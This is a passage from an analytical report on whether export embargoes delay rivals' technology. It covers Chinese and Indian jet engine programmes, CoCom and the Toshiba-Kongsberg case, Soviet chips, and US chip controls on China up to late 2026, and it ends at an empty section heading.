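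A shorter time is plausible on either reading. A ship's turbine can be heavier than a fighter's and run at lower temperatures, and a warship with several engines stays afloat if one stops. Collins and Erickson (2011), in *A Chinese “Heart” for Large Civilian and Military Aircraft*, note that a jet engine that performs poorly can still drive a frigate or destroyer well. China also had help from Ukraine, which inherited the Soviet Union's main factory for warship turbines and sold China both engines and the technology to produce them.

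Helicopters use turboshafts, in which the turbine drives a rotor instead of producing a jet. China's Z-10 attack helicopter used an interim engine during development, as the J-20 did in service. Pratt & Whitney Canada supplied engines for the prototypes in the early 2000s, and in 2012 the company pleaded guilty in an American court to illegally exporting the US-made software that controlled them. The production Z-10 has a Chinese engine, the WZ-9, which is reportedly weaker than the Canadian one and gives the helicopter less power than its designers had wanted. The date when work on the WZ-9 began is too uncertain to calculate how long its development took.

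### The airliner engine and the 2025 suspension

The C919 is China's competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. Its engine, the LEAP-1C, is made by CFM International, a joint venture between GE and Safran. COMAC, which makes the C919, has been able to buy the LEAP-1C except for a few weeks in 2025. The Chinese engine meant to replace it, the CJ-1000A, is therefore a useful test of how long China takes to develop an engine when it can buy a foreign one.

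aakash dates the start of the programme to 2009. Liang (2025), in *Breaking the hold*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, dates it to 2011. Engineers assembled the first prototype in 2017 and flew the engine on a Y-20 transport in 2023. Every target date for finishing it has slipped or looks likely to:

- The original plan was to reach production by 2015.
- In April 2011 the state newspaper Global Times expected a Chinese engine in service "around 2020".
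- In June 2025 Liang expected the CJ-1000A to replace the LEAP-1C fully by 2027.
- aakash expects Chinese certification in 2027 at the earliest, and use on the C919 no sooner than 2030.

The engine was still in flight testing when Chopra published his comparison in July 2026. Neither American nor European regulators are expected to approve it, aakash writes, so it will probably serve only the Chinese market.

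Collins and Erickson doubted the early dates at the time. The company developing the engine planned to spend about $300 million a year on research, while Rolls-Royce, GE and Pratt & Whitney had each spent between $1.4 billion and $2 billion in 2010. The company hoped to have 500 design and development staff by the end of 2011, but an industry expert told them that a home-grown airliner engine could require 5,000 to 10,000 workers or more. They also noted that certification requires a maker to disclose how it designed an engine, which makes stolen technology hard to hide. Makers of military engines do not face that obstacle.

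The C919 itself was also late. COMAC planned to have it in service in 2016, but it made its first commercial flight in 2023. COMAC could buy the LEAP-1C engine throughout, so the delay had little to do with engine supply.

On 29 May 2025 the US Commerce Department suspended exports to China of technology for the C919, including its engines. It let GE resume shipments about five weeks later, in early July, as the two countries eased a trade dispute in which China had restricted rare earth exports. Liang writes that COMAC had been stockpiling LEAP-1C engines since 2023 and had enough for several years of deliveries. The suspension was too short to test that claim. COMAC had delivered only 18 C919s by the end of April 2025, so a modest stock would have lasted a while, but filling its more than 1,400 orders would take at least 2,800 engines.

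Liang argues that such cutoffs only spur Chinese manufacturers on. The CJ-1000A is weak evidence for this, because China began the programme at least 14 years before the suspension. The threat of a cutoff may have encouraged the programme from the start, but the engine was still late.

### Eight programmes side by side

The table below combines these cases with the four Chinese fighter engines. It counts the years from when a government or company began each programme, or ordered the copying, to the first regular service. For unfinished programmes, it gives "at least" the years they have run up to 2026, and for the cancelled WS-6, at least the years it lasted. Where sources disagree about when an unfinished programme began, the table uses the latest plausible date, which gives the smallest number.

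| Engine | Start | First regular service | Years | Help received | Embargo or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet RD-45 (Nene copy) | 1947 | 1949 | 2 | Purchased engines, factory visits, stolen documents | None |
| Chinese ship turbines | Undated | Undated | About 15 | Ukrainian engines and production technology | None from Ukraine |
| CJ-1000A | 2009 or 2011 | Not yet | At least 15 | Staff hired from abroad | LEAP-1C on sale except for five weeks in 2025 |
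| WS-6 | 1964 | Never; cancelled in 1984 | At least 20 | Features borrowed from British and American engines | No foreign supplier |
| WS-10 | Mid-1980s | About 2010 | About 25 | CFM56 and AL-31 to study, Russian experts | Western arms embargo from 1989; Russia sold engines but withheld software |
| WS-15 | 1990s | Unconfirmed | At least 27 | Little known | No equivalent on sale |
| WS-9 (Spey) | 1975 | About 2004 | 29 | Full licence, machine tools, training | None on the Spey |
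| Kaveri | 1986 | Not yet | At least 40 | Russian test flights and facilities | Sanctions after 1998 |

The medians that follow are this reference's own calculations. The eight numbers range from 2 years to at least 40. Four of them are minimums, which will grow, or would have grown if the work had continued. If these minimums are treated as exact, the middle two numbers are 20 and 25, and the resulting median of 22.5 years is too low.

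Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They often use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient only for as long as someone was observing them. Applied to the engines, it works as follows:

1. One of eight programmes finished after 2 years, leaving 87.5 percent unfinished.
2. One of the remaining seven, the ship turbines, finished after 15 years, leaving 75 percent.
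3. The CJ-1000A and the WS-6 then drop out of the count, because nobody has observed them beyond 15 and 20 years.
4. At 25 years, one of the four programmes still in the count finished, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to 56 percent.
5. The WS-15 drops out at 27 years. At 29 years one of the last two finished, which halves the estimate to 28 percent.

The median is 29 years, where the estimate first falls below half. Leaving out the Nene copy, the ship turbines or both does not change it, but the date chosen for the WS-9 does. If the WS-9's service began only in 2013, when Holderness and colleagues say China produced home-grown engines, the median rises to 38 years. If the factory had finished in the ten years expected in the 1970s, the median would be 25. For a long stretch of the WS-9's 29 years, hardly anyone in China was making the engine, so the lower end of this range is the better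 guide to how long a determined government would take.

### What weakens the estimate

The table has only eight cases, and they are not independent. Six are Chinese, and several of those shared factories, engineers and budgets, so a bad decade for China's aviation industry slowed more than one of them. The cases are also famous ones. Writers often discuss the Nene because the Soviets copied it so quickly and the Kaveri because it has taken so long, but they write less about an engine that arrived in 12 years without trouble. The table omits Japan and South Korea, whose engine programmes could move the median in either direction.

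The starting dates are also uncertain. A reader who says he served at India's military flight-testing centre commented on Chopra's article that an official had announced the Kaveri in 1979, seven years before the usual date. The WS-10 may also have begun about five years before the date in the table. Programmes often begin as small, unrecorded studies, and governments prefer to date them from when funding began.

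A Soviet factory in 1947 had to match an engine whose turbine ran at about 850°C, while the makers of the WS-15 and the Kaveri need blades that survive gas above 1,500°C, with internal cooling, ceramic coatings and single-crystal casting that did not exist in 1947. The countries also started from different positions. The Soviet Union had just fought a world war with one of the world's largest aircraft industries, China in 1964 had experience only with simpler turbojets, and India in 1986 had mostly built foreign engines under licence. A country that starts now can use better simulations and machine tools than any of them had, but it also has to build a more difficult engine.

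The median is a development time, so it is longer than the component delay, which counts only the years an embargo adds. The engines with a willing foreign seller or teacher look quicker to develop as a group, but two of them, the Nene copy and the ship turbines, were also the easiest to make. Among fighter turbofans, the WS-9 took 29 years to develop with a full licence, and the WS-10 took about 25 without one.

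The CJ-1000A is another rough comparison. If it enters service in 2030, it will have taken 19 to 21 years, even though COMAC could buy the LEAP-1C for almost all of that time. That is four to six years less than the WS-10 took. The embargo might explain the whole difference, but China also had far more money and experienced engineers in 2010 than in 1986, which would have shortened the work anyway. On this evidence, the embargo added perhaps five years to the WS-10, and quite possibly fewer.

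## What Cold War technology embargoes achieved

CoCom, the Western committee that embargoed the Soviet bloc, lasted 45 years and had common lists and regular meetings, whereas the European arms embargo of 1989 left each government to decide what it would stop selling to China. Of the last century's embargoes, CoCom's should be the most likely to have caused a delay that historians can measure. American officials tried to estimate its effect, but their figures do not agree.

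### How CoCom worked

According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" instead of a treaty, which suited governments that did not want to publicise their discrimination against Soviet trade. By the 1980s the members were the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and 11 western European countries. They withheld listed goods from the Soviet Union and its allies and, through a related body called ChinCom, from China. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were not members, and the Soviets obtained these goods both from them and through them.

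CoCom kept separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. An item belonged on the industrial list if it was designed for producing arms, if it contained know-how that would directly help an arms industry, or if the Soviet bloc was short of it and unlikely to overcome the shortage. The third criterion is close to the modern idea of a chokepoint.

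CoCom members had to agree unanimously on what to embargo and on exceptions allowing a member to sell an embargoed item. But each government could approve sales itself for the less sensitive half of the industrial list. Enforcement was up to each country's customs officers and police. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, and it could not punish a member that broke the rules.

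Wrubel gives the example of the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then relented because the Soviets could get the same presses from France. CoCom blocked the American sale anyway, because France had never admitted to supplying any. Investigators found that the French had exported them without asking CoCom.

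CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. It has 42 participants, including Russia, and names no target country. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as essentially a forum for exchanging information, in which each government decides for itself what to sell.

### What officials thought it achieved

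The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno collect the best-known estimates of CoCom's effect. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed export control work at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, who wrote the authoritative study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on their military development.

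Mountain said only that the controls contributed to the lead, so their share could have been one year or four. He was also assessing his own office. The CIA's finding implies that the embargo had some effect, although it is often cited as a sign of failure. If getting the embargoed goods helped the Soviets catch up, going without them must have slowed them down.

The Pentagon later estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s, and blamed Soviet acquisition of Western technology. The estimate drew on papers from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, supplied by a Soviet defector code-named Farewell. To close the gap that quickly, Soviet industry would have had to cover about 16 years of American progress in ten. That would be an impressive feat, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure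 of two to five years in 1978, midway through the period.

All these figures measure a lead, not the delay caused by an embargo, and a lead can grow without an embargo if the leader speeds up. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), this was happening in computing, where rapid Western and Japanese advances had overwhelmed Soviet progress.

### Soviet computers and chips

Soviet engineers had designed their own computers since the 1950s, but factories built them in small numbers and supplied them with little software. IBM began selling its System/360 family in the mid-1960s and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970. A customer could move to a larger model without rewriting programs. In the late 1960s Moscow and its allies decided to build their own family, called Ryad, based on the same design. They hoped to save time and money, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD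 Computer Program*, but the programme fell at least three years behind schedule. IBM announced the successor to the 360 in 1970, before Soviet factories were producing Ryad machines in quantity.

Engineers who copy a product cannot start until the original is on sale, and by the time they have taken it apart and adapted the design to their own factories, the leader has moved on. Lind and Mastanduno credit this argument to the historian Chris Miller, who thinks that copying condemned the Soviet Union to permanent backwardness.

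The CIA found that most Soviet microprocessors followed American models and appeared four to seven years after the originals. The Soviet counterpart of Intel's 8080, for example, dates from 1978, four years after the 8080. Soviet engineers could also design their own chips. An American firm examined a Soviet processor in 1978 and found no obvious foreign model for it.

| US lead over the Soviet Union | Date | Years |
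|---|---|---|
| Electronics, with controls contributing (Mountain) | 1978 | 2–5 |
| Microelectronics (Pentagon) | Mid-1970s | 10–12 |
| Microelectronics (Pentagon) | Mid-1980s | 4–6 |
| Microprocessors (CIA) | 1985 | 4–6 |
| Memory chips (CIA) | 1985 | 3–5 |
| Supercomputers (CIA) | 1985 | At least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic storage (CIA) | 1985 | More than 10 |

The CIA's figures compare the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products, and its analysts thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the gap. Companies outside the communist bloc shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output also kept quality down. American chipmakers attributed much of their high yield to large production runs, which quickly show which steps ruin the chips.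 Xi'an's engine builders lacked this kind of production experience with the Spey.

The Pentagon's surprising figures may be due to its choice of measure. Judged by when the first Soviet copies appeared, the lag in microprocessors was about four years in 1978 and four to six in 1985, so it hardly changed. The Pentagon may have been counting production equipment, where the Soviets started further back and acquired a great deal. The CIA reported that in the late 1970s alone they obtained thousands of pieces of Western microelectronic equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviets equipped Zelenograd, their equivalent of Silicon Valley, "literally from scratch" with Western technology. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, which a shrinking lead would help justify. The CIA, in the same year, expected the lead in computing to grow slightly.

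The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and the Western embargo is not among them. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained nothing by taking risks with new products. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had already done, so they repeated the work. Design institutes designed products that factories could not make. Some officials worried that computers would weaken the state's control of information.

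A factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how much difference these habits could make. The Soviets bought it complete from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, an expensive type that military designers liked because it resisted radiation. The firm supplied enough documentation for the Soviets to build duplicate plants. It handed over the factory in December 1976, the same year it stopped making this type of memory itself. The factory could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The Japanese equipment worked, but the Soviet metals that went into it were of poor quality.

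The Soviet lag of several years in computer components probably delayed most weapons by much less. The CIA believed that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military projects, and that civilian users and eastern European allies bore most of the shortages. Soviet designers also tended to avoid complex weapons that depended on computers. The CIA expected the lag to matter for ballistic missile defence, which needs very fast calculation, and for large command systems that process data as it arrives.

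### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules concerned submarine propellers. Propeller blades make noise by forming bubbles that collapse. They also make a regular beat as they cut through the hull's wake, which seabed microphones can pick up from hundreds of miles away. In the 1970s American forces could usually track Soviet submarines by their noise, and the Soviets learned this from John Walker, their spy in the US Navy.

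In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, which agreed to sell four milling machines that could move along nine axes at once. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machines with more than two. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The sellers told their governments that the machines had two axes and were for a civilian site in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines.

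Lind and Mastanduno add that Toshiba Machine had earlier turned the Soviets down but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

American officials first raised the Toshiba sale with Tokyo in 1986, and the Japanese government denied the breach three times before admitting it in mid-1987. By then the dispute was about how much harm the sale had done. A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*) that a secret American intelligence assessment had found that the Soviets gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. King's College London reports damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate the damage.

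The main objection is that Soviet submarines were getting quieter before the machines could have helped. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defence commentator, pointed out that the submarines had become quieter from around 1980, while the first machines left Japan in 1982 or 1983. The head of Wako Koeki's Moscow office, who had interpreted for the Japanese technicians, said that the machines were not fully tested until autumn 1984. The Soviet Union had launched its newest attack submarines, the Akula and Sierra classes, by the middle of that year, so Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected them. The older Victor III class entered service in the late 1970s, and the head of the US Navy later testified that it was quieter than the Navy had estimated.

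Other officials disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes a government source as saying that French milling machines were already in the Soviet Union, "but the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By the time a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine in 1988, American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

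Polmar's account is the most convincing. A submarine's noise comes from its engines, its pumps and the water flowing past its hull as well as from its propeller, and the Soviets had worked on all of these. The new machines would let them make good propellers faster and more cheaply, and possibly make quieter ones, but mostly for later submarines. The machines were still valuable, because Soviet tools had not been accurate enough to make the quiet propellers that Soviet spies had learned about. The embargo on milling machines therefore probably delayed quiet propellers by some years and quiet submarines by rather less.

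The Pentagon's larger figure also helped it argue for more money. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's personal account, describes many Defense Department officials using and leaking the agency's findings to seek more funding for submarines and anti-submarine warfare. Some members of Congress used the same findings against Japan, whose trade surplus already angered them.

### Lists that grew, goods that leaked, allies that quarrelled

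Lind and Mastanduno argue from the experience of CoCom that controls expand over time, that the target gets the goods anyway, and that enforcement sets allies against one another. The Toshiba affair illustrates two of these lessons.

The lists grew partly because officials changed their minds about what to protect. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department, argued that the United States should guard design and manufacturing know-how more closely than finished products. The history of jet engines supports this advice, but civilian and military factories often use the same know-how. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies eventually ran to 800 pages. By the late 1980s the main American control list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for trying a dissident, invading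 Afghanistan and cracking down in Poland. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that were sold in ordinary shops.

A lot of technology got past the embargoes through theft and legal sales. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, roughly a hundred of them from the embassy in Tokyo. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions to the embargo each year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. These machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

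The quarrels arose mostly because Washington applied its own rules to its allies' firms. It alone required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting American goods, and some allies thought this infringed their sovereignty. After the Toshiba affair, the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba products, including the parent company's, for up to five years, and in 1988 Congress passed a trade law with sanctions against the firms involved. In Japan, the time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed, so a court convicted Toshiba Machine of supplying parts and software afterwards and fined it 2 million yen, about $15,700. The government also barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London says cost it an estimated $100 million or more.

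These disputes arose even though trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of members' total trade and the Soviet army was near several of their borders. Lind and Mastanduno expect the current disputes over selling chipmaking tools to China to be harder to settle, because China is a far bigger customer and most of the suppliers feel less threatened by it.

Historical evidence is strong that the embargo lists grew, technology leaked and allies quarrelled, because the lists, exception requests and court cases are on record. No comparable record exists of the weapons the Soviet Union would have built with open access to Western technology.

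### How much of the lag to credit to the embargo

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". In their view, it obtained much of the technology it needed, but its factories could not put it to use, spread it and improve on it. If they are right, most of the Soviet lag would have existed without the embargo.

The Yerevan factory supports them, because it failed even though the Soviets had roughly what open supply would have given them. Similarly, Hanson found that importing Western chemical plants left the Soviets dependent on further imports. Managers at one plant were so unwilling to rely on their own judgement that they made British suppliers rewrite the instructions to specify how many times to turn a valve, and with which hands.

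But the embargo probably caused some of the trouble with absorption. A factory that buys a machine through a dummy company gets no installers, training or spare parts, and cannot order the matching machine for the next step. In Leningrad, where the Soviets had all the help they wanted, the milling machines worked. Toshiba Machine's technicians installed them, and the contracts provided for five years of service. The interpreter recalled that Soviet technicians watched the installation by day, repeated it nearby at night and came back exhausted the next morning.

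The embargo delayed Soviet microprocessors by perhaps one to three years, around the lower end of Mountain's range, though only a rough estimate is possible. Soviet microprocessors were four to six years behind in 1985, so the embargo cannot have delayed them by much more than six years. Some of that lag was the time any copier needs to study and adapt a new chip, and some came from quotas, secrecy and bad materials. The estimate could be too low, because without the embargo the Soviets might have bought whole chip factories and the services to run them, as several Asian countries did, and learned much faster. It could also be too high, because they might have bought chips and never learned to make them.

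For weapons, the effect was probably smaller still, except in areas such as missile defence that needed the fastest computers. As Lind and Mastanduno point out, the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom's controls. The controls may have made that rivalry more expensive for the Soviets, who had to use money and agents to acquire what other countries could order.

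### Controls before and after CoCom

Britain tried much earlier to keep its textile machinery to itself. Parliament restricted exports of the new cotton machines from 1774. It also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in an English mill, sailed to the United States anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island, about 19 years after the first water-powered cotton mill opened in England. Nobody can say how many of those years the law added, since Americans also lacked capital and mechanics. The law couldn't keep the design secret because one man could memorize it, but Parliament didn't lift the last export restrictions until 1843.

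In the 1990s, the United States limited exports of fast computers and chips to China, setting the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Washington hoped to keep China two generations behind, but James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says it never succeeded. He explains that buyers could link several chips, each below the limit, to match a faster one. Ordinary chips also improved so quickly that officials had to keep raising the limit to match what foreign firms were selling.

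A fixed performance limit becomes outdated when civilian demand drives the technology past it. Millions of people wanted faster computers, so machines that counted as advanced when officials wrote the rule were soon in offices and schools. Turbine blades for fighter engines have no such mass market, so a limit on them could make sense for decades.

Lewis thinks that American controls have generally hurt American firms without denying rivals much. His other examples include satellites, where European makers replaced American parts and advertised the result as free of American rules, and drones, where Turkey built its own after the United States refused to sell. His examples are all failures that he chose to make a point, and he does not estimate what China or Turkey would have done with open supply. He allows for a few successes and names one, designs for military jet engine components, which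 he attributes to controls that covered the know-how for making the parts as well as the parts themselves.

China's experience partly supports this exception. It never had access to the best American hot-section designs, and it took a long time to develop its WS-10 engine. But it took even longer to produce the Spey, for which it had a full licence. Controls on engine know-how may therefore look more successful than controls on computers largely because engines are hard to copy even with help.

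## Chip and chipmaking controls since 2019

CoCom's members tried to withhold machine tools that several countries could make, so the Soviets could usually try another seller. The chip controls that began in 2019 concentrate on products with far fewer makers. Only ASML sells EUV lithography machines, so one Dutch decision was enough to keep them out of China.

### How the controls grew

In July 2019 American officials persuaded the Dutch government to cancel ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. In May 2019 Washington had put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List, which barred American firms from supplying it without a licence. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could still manufacture Huawei's designs.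 In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American equipment, as every advanced factory does, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. The ban covered only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Most chipmaking equipment can be used for several generations of chips, so SMIC could keep buying much of what it needed.

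The American rules of October 2022 applied to all of China. They covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for advanced factories, and they barred American engineers from helping those factories. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls, which did not entirely match the American ones. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on AI chips, because Nvidia, the dominant maker, had designed slightly slower chips for China that stayed under the old limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to the controls.

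The United States then loosened its controls. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, three months after stopping them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Permission did not guarantee sales, since Chinese officials had urged companies not to buy the H20.

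### The rules and bills in December 2026

Until November 2026, American controls restricted where a chip went but not who used it. The investor Stephen Wu explained in eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) that Nvidia chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". In a press release on 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against such remote access, which took effect four days later.

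*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the rule's terms. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 300 of its B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

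The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bill before Congress, would tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that allies with large chip industries would have 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would restrict their companies' equipment itself. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill.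 It also covers servicing, according to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Limits on servicing could affect Chinese factories sooner than a ban on new machines would, because the factories already own many ASML machines that need spare parts and skilled maintenance.

The Dutch government is campaigning against the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that he would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the bill is too broad and may be delayed until next year.

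ASML's accounts support Lind and Mastanduno's expectation that such quarrels would be harder to settle than CoCom's. China still made up roughly 16 percent of the company's net sales in the first half of 2026, even though ASML is not allowed to sell its best machines there.

### How DUV machines print 7 nm chips

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens:

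smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce with better masks and lighting, but never below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion DUV machine uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm in theory and 38 to 40 nm in a factory, so it can print lines about 80 nm apart. An EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can print lines less than 30 nm apart.

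"7 nm" is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement of anything on the chip. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm, half the smallest spacing that a DUV machine can print in one exposure. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) puts the limit for a single DUV exposure at the 28 nm generation.

Multipatterning gets past this limit in two main ways. In one, the factory prints every other line, etches those lines into the layer beneath, coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines in the gaps. The second set must land within two or three nanometres of its proper place, or neighbouring lines touch. In the other, the factory prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines, leaving two lines of film for each one. Repeating this gives four times the original number. The process spaces the lines correctly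 by itself, but they all run parallel, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful shapes.

Each extra pass takes time on an expensive lithography machine and requires more etching and coating. It also adds a chance that dust, misalignment or uneven etching will ruin the chip. If each extra pass spoiled 1 percent of the chips, 30 extra passes would leave 74 percent usable. TSMC profitably made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines in 2018, but the number of passes rises steeply for finer chips, which is why the leading makers moved to EUV for 5 nm.

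### Huawei's phone chip and SMIC's lag

Huawei released a phone in August 2023 with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. Analysts who took the phone apart found that SMIC had made the processor with a 7 nm process. SMIC had shipped a simpler 7 nm chip, for mining bitcoin, as early as 2021.

Huawei's 2023 phone surprised Washington, but it also showed how far the controls had set the company back. Its 2020 flagship had a 5 nm chip made by TSMC, a manufacturing generation ahead of the 2023 chip. In between, Huawei fitted its phones with 4G chips that Qualcomm supplied under licence. Much like the Russian engines in the J-10, these were foreign substitutes, but they came from the country imposing the embargo.

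Judging by the dates of first products, the controls have not clearly lengthened SMIC's lag behind the leading chipmakers. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in late 2019, about five years after Intel. It shipped its first 7 nm chip in 2021, three years after TSMC. In late 2025 it made a phone chip for Huawei with a process between 7 and 5 nm, five years after TSMC's first 5 nm chips. The lag has ranged from three years to five or slightly more, just as the Soviet lag in microprocessors hardly changed between 1978 and 1985.

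As in the Soviet case, counting first products leaves out volume, cost and yield. SMIC also made all these chips largely on foreign equipment, including ASML's DUV machines. Their production is evidence that China found a way to make advanced chips without EUV, but not that it had replaced the foreign suppliers.

### AI chips and their memory

Huawei's AI chips, called Ascend, are much larger than phone chips, which makes them more vulnerable to a poor process. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of chips that escape them is roughly

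yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. An Ascend processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, covers about 6.5 square centimetres, and a phone chip about one. A factory that gets 40 percent of its Ascend dies to work would have about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The same factory would get about 87 percent of its phone chips to work. Huawei's success with phones is therefore a poor guide to how cheaply it can make AI chips.

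Huawei publishes neither its yields nor its output. The 40 percent figure comes from a Financial Times report of February 2025, which put the yield a year earlier at 20 percent. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, then in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. These figures are more than a year old, and Kessler had reason to stress that his controls were working. Still, the reported plan implies that output was rising quickly.

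TSMC, not SMIC, made some of the dies. Published estimates put the number at between two and three million before TSMC discovered in late 2024 that they were going to Huawei. Each 910C contains two dies, so that stock could account for a million or more chips. Huawei's sales of those chips are not evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

High-bandwidth memory may have limited Huawei more than processors did. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. To shorten the wait, makers stack eight or more memory chips, connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires through the silicon and place the stack right beside the processor. If one layer or connection fails, the whole stack may be useless. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

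Huawei bought large stocks of high-bandwidth memory before the American ban of December 2024. In September 2025 it announced that its next chips, the Ascend 950 series, would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design, with the first chip due early in 2026. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main maker of ordinary memory, is also developing high-bandwidth memory. Neither company has published how many stacks it makes or how many of them work.

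Huawei said in September 2026 that the chip generation after the 950 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, eNCA reported. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

### Home-made immersion DUV machines

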